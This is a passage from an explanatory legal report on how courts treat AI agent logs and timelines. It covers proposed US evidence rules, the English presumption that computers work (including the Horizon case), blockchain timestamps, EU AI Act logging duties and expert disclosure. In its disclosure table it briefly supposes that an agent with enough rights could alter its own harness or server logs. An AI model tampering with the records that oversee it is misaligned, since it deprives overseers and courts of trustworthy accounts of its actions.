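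In May 2026 the committee revised the rule but didn't advance it. The new version covers only products of artificial intelligence, requires advance notice, and normally requires an expert to explain how the system reliably produced the evidence. The committee's overseeing body also declined to act in June, according to Proskauer's *Machine-Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules*. Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) estimated that any version was more than three years from taking effect. LCJ's *Suggested Topics and Questions for Consideration* explains that the committee scheduled an October symposium on whether the rule was needed at all. Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* reports that officials are "inching toward mothballing" the project.

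Even if the revised rule took effect, it would probably not apply to the three original log lines. It covers AI output that would count as expert testimony if a person gave it, while "delete sent 14:02:10.9" is a record written by ordinary software. The rule could apply to a timeline that a language model assembled from thousands of entries, as in the July 2026 investigations. Under the draft committee note, a judge would consider what records such a system keeps, what it deletes, and whether anyone can reproduce its output. These questions are worth asking about a timeline even if the rule never takes effect.

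The committee also has a draft Rule 901(c) on deepfakes, which it is holding in reserve because few courts have had to deal with them. In a survey of federal judges, only fifteen reported encountering deepfakes in court. The draft covers any evidence that generative AI has fabricated "in whole or in part", including text. It could therefore apply if the customer claimed that the agent had invented entry 4812. The customer would first need enough evidence for a reasonable person to believe the entry was fabricated. The operator would then have to show that the entry was more likely than not authentic, a higher standard than Rule 901 normally sets.

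### The British presumption that computers work

In criminal cases in England and Wales, the court presumes that a computer was working properly unless there is evidence that it wasn't. *Computer says guilty* (Green, 2023) gives the classic wording, which is that courts "presume that mechanical instruments were in order at the material time", where "mechanical instruments" include computers.

The law used to take the opposite approach. Section 69 of a 1984 act required anyone relying on a computer's record to show that the computer had been operating properly, or that any fault had not affected the record. The UK government's *Use of evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings* (2025) says that the Law Commission, which advises on law reform, recommended abolishing section 69 in 1997. The presumption replaced it in 2000. Now, if the defence can show that the software may have malfunctioned,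 the prosecution must prove that it was working.

The presumption that computers work correctly tends to favour whoever runs the software, because they usually hold the evidence of a malfunction. This went wrong with Horizon, the Post Office's accounting system. Horizon reported shortfalls in the accounts of local branches, and the Post Office prosecuted the subpostmasters who ran them. It relied on the presumption in those cases, according to Bentham's Gaze's *The legal rule that computers are presumed to be operating correctly*. There were reportedly more than 900 convictions between 1999 and 2015 (Mayer Brown, 2025).

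In December 2019 Mr Justice Fraser ruled in a civil case brought by subpostmasters that errors in Horizon could have caused such shortfalls. He also found that staff at Fujitsu, which supplied the system, could change branch accounts remotely. A subpostmaster whose only evidence was the Post Office's record was in much the same position as the customer who has only the operator's harness log. Both would need the other side's fault reports and access records to challenge that evidence.

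The database dispute would normally be a civil case. Mayer Brown points out that the civil equivalent of section 69 was repealed in 1995 and that no presumption replaced it. An operator in an English civil court should therefore expect to have to prove that its clocks and logs were reliable if the customer disputes them.

Reform has been slow. The UK government opened a review in January 2025 and acknowledged in its press release, *Use of computer evidence in court to be interrogated*, that Horizon had proved the presumption flawed. The review closed to submissions that April. In February 2026 the legal charity JUSTICE briefed Parliament on an amendment that would set admissibility requirements for computer evidence (JUSTICE, *Victims and Courts Bill*, 2026).

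The House of Lords debated the reliability of computer evidence again on 10 March. In Parallel Parliament's record, *Victims and Courts Bill Debate* (2026), Lord Beamish complains that the government has put the issue in the "too hard to deal with" category. Global Relay's *UK minister hints at change in controversial legal presumption on computer evidence* reports a more hopeful statement from the minister Lord Stockwood, who said work was under way to bring the matter to a "logical conclusion". The presumption still appears to be in force.

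The proposed reform might not cover agents' logs. The government wants it to cover evidence that software generates, such as Horizon's accounts, and to exclude what a device only records, such as text messages and photographs. An agent's transcript contains both. An approval might be a recorded message from a person, while the time beside it and the statement that a command succeeded come from software. If a court treated the whole transcript as a recording, the reform would not cover the parts most likely to be wrong.

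### Blockchain timestamps in court

Courts and legislatures have dealt with blockchain evidence mostly in disputes about copyright and business records. In June 2018 the Hangzhou Internet Court in China decided a claim that a website had copied an article without permission. The claimant had used an outside service to capture the web page and its source code, and the service had placed a digest of the capture in a blockchain. The court accepted the evidence after examining the service's independence and how it had captured and stored the page.

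That September, China's Supreme People's Court issued rules directing the country's internet courts to accept electronic data if a party can prove its authenticity with electronic signatures, trusted timestamps, digests, blockchains or similar means. Under further rules issued in 2021, if data stored on a blockchain matches its digest, a court may find that nobody changed it after it was stored, unless there is evidence to the contrary. A party with good reason can still dispute whether the data was genuine before then. In the database dispute, the operator could answer a claim that someone altered its log the following week, but would still have to defend the log against claims about the nine minutes before publication.

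Under a 2016 Vermont statute, a blockchain record is self-authenticating if a qualified person swears to certain details, including when it entered the blockchain. The court then presumes that the record is authentic and that the time of entry is correct. The statute expressly excludes any presumption that the contents are true. A Bitcoin block's stated time can be wrong by an hour or more, so presuming it correct could mislead a court that needs to know the order of events minutes apart.

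In March 2025 a court in Marseille decided a copyright case between the fashion house AZ Factory and Valeria Moda, a company accused of copying its clothes. AZ Factory had registered its designs through a blockchain timestamping service in 2021. The court treated the timestamps as part of the evidence that AZ Factory owned the rights, even though they were not qualified under eIDAS. But the court only needed to date the designs to within weeks or months.

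None of these disputes involved an AI agent. No well-known ruling yet addresses the order of events in an agent's log, although a lower court or an arbitrator may have decided the question in an unpublished ruling. The first judges to face the question will have to adapt rules written for documents and simpler machines.

### Logging and reporting under the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act sets duties for regulators to enforce, but it doesn't determine what evidence a court will believe. Its main logging rules apply only to high-risk systems, such as those employers use to select job applicants. An agent that maintains ordinary customer databases would probably not count as high-risk unless it served as a safety component of critical infrastructure.

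| Article | Duty |
|---|---|
| 12 | A high-risk system must be able to record events automatically throughout its lifetime. |
| 19 | The provider must keep the logs under its control for a suitable period, at least six months unless other law requires otherwise. |
| 26 | The deployer, meaning the organisation that uses the system, must keep the logs under its own control for at least as long. It must also monitor the system and report serious incidents to the provider and the authorities. |
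| 73 | The provider must report a serious incident to the national authority. |

The 2026 amendments postponed Articles 12, 19 and 26. They now apply from 2 December 2027 to high-risk uses listed in the Act, such as recruitment and credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that EU safety law already regulates, such as machinery and medical devices. Sharif's draft log format still gives 2 August 2026 as the date of full application. Article 73 is in a different chapter, but it also concerns high-risk systems, so its practical effect depends on whether a system is classified as high-risk.

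**None of the four articles requires outside proof of time.** Article 12 requires logs that help identify risks and monitor the system, but sets no limit on clock error. It mentions times only for remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd, where the log must record the start and end of each use. Even then, the provider may take the times from the machine's own clock. The final version of Article 12 doesn't require logs to follow recognised standards. Sharif writes that it does, but that wording comes from an earlier proposal. Sharif's format recommends an outside timestamp only for agents at its two highest levels of identity checking.

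The deadlines in Article 73 create a timing question of their own. A provider must report as soon as it has established that its system caused the incident, or probably did. It also has a final deadline, counted from when it became aware of the incident:

| Type of incident | Final deadline |
|---|---|
| Most serious incidents | 15 days |
| A death | 10 days |
| A widespread infringement, or serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |

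The regulator may need to know both when the agent caused the harm and when the provider learned of it. An email or support ticket can be better evidence of when the provider learned than the agent's log. A provider with an unfinished timeline can still meet the reporting deadline by sending an incomplete report first and adding details later.

Article 73 also requires the provider to inform the authorities before altering the system in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes. The machine may still correct its own clock, so the provider should record the clock's offset first. It should also request copies of logs held by outside parties early, because the Act's six-month minimum retention period covers only logs under the provider's or deployer's control.

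International guidance is even less specific. The second Singapore Consensus (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026) is an agreement on safety research and practice among more than 100 contributors from 13 countries. Its ten principles for managing the risks of agents include auditability and traceable identity. Traceable identity matters when several agents or people share an account. Bengio and colleagues describe the consensus as a scientific document, not a policy one, so it isn't binding. A lawyer could still cite it as evidence that experts expected organisations to keep records others could audit.

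### What an expert should disclose

An expert who presents an agent timeline should give the court enough information to disagree with it. For every log, the expert should state who wrote it, what its times mark, how wrong its clock could be, and who could have changed the entries. With the evidence described so far, the database dispute would look like this:

| | Harness log | Database server's log | Approval service's log |
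|---|---|---|---|
| Source | the operator's harness | the server that deleted the database | a third company |
| What the time marks | possibly the event, possibly when the harness wrote the line | the deletion, but not the command's arrival | the click |
| Clock bounds | 2.4 to 2.7 seconds ahead of the database server, if the offset was steady | within 0.05 seconds of true time | within 0.05 seconds of true time |
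| Outside proof of date | token showing that entry 4812 existed by 14:02:08.8 | none | none |
| Who could have altered it | the operator, and the agent if it had enough rights | the server's administrators, and the agent if it had enough rights | the third company's administrators |
| Possible gaps | refusals, and calls the harness didn't log | when the command arrived | refusals and expired requests, unless the company has supplied them |

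The expert should explain the basis for each clock bound. A bound of "within 0.05 seconds" might come from saved NTP measurements or from the administrator's recollection, and a court should trust the measurements much more. The expert should also list any requested records that weren't provided and explain why, because a log that expired under a fixed retention policy is different from one that the operator deleted after the complaint.

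The statement should name the software that merged the logs and disclose any use of language models, because their mistakes can go unnoticed, as they did in the July 2026 investigation. An expert who relies on a model's summary should check the important entries against the original logs and list the entries checked. The expert should also keep the original files, their digests and the calculations so that the other side's expert can repeat the work.

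The conclusion needs its conditions attached. For the database dispute, an expert could write:

> The click came at least 0.8 seconds before the deletion, if both records are genuine and both clocks were within 0.05 seconds of true time. The logs do not establish who clicked, whether that person saw this command, or whether the agent waited for the click before sending it.

An expert who writes only "a human approved the deletion first" is asking the court to accept several facts that the clocks can't prove. English civil courts require experts to summarise the range of opinion on a disputed matter and give reasons for their own. For a timeline, that summary should include any other order of events that fits the evidence and identify the record that would rule it out.
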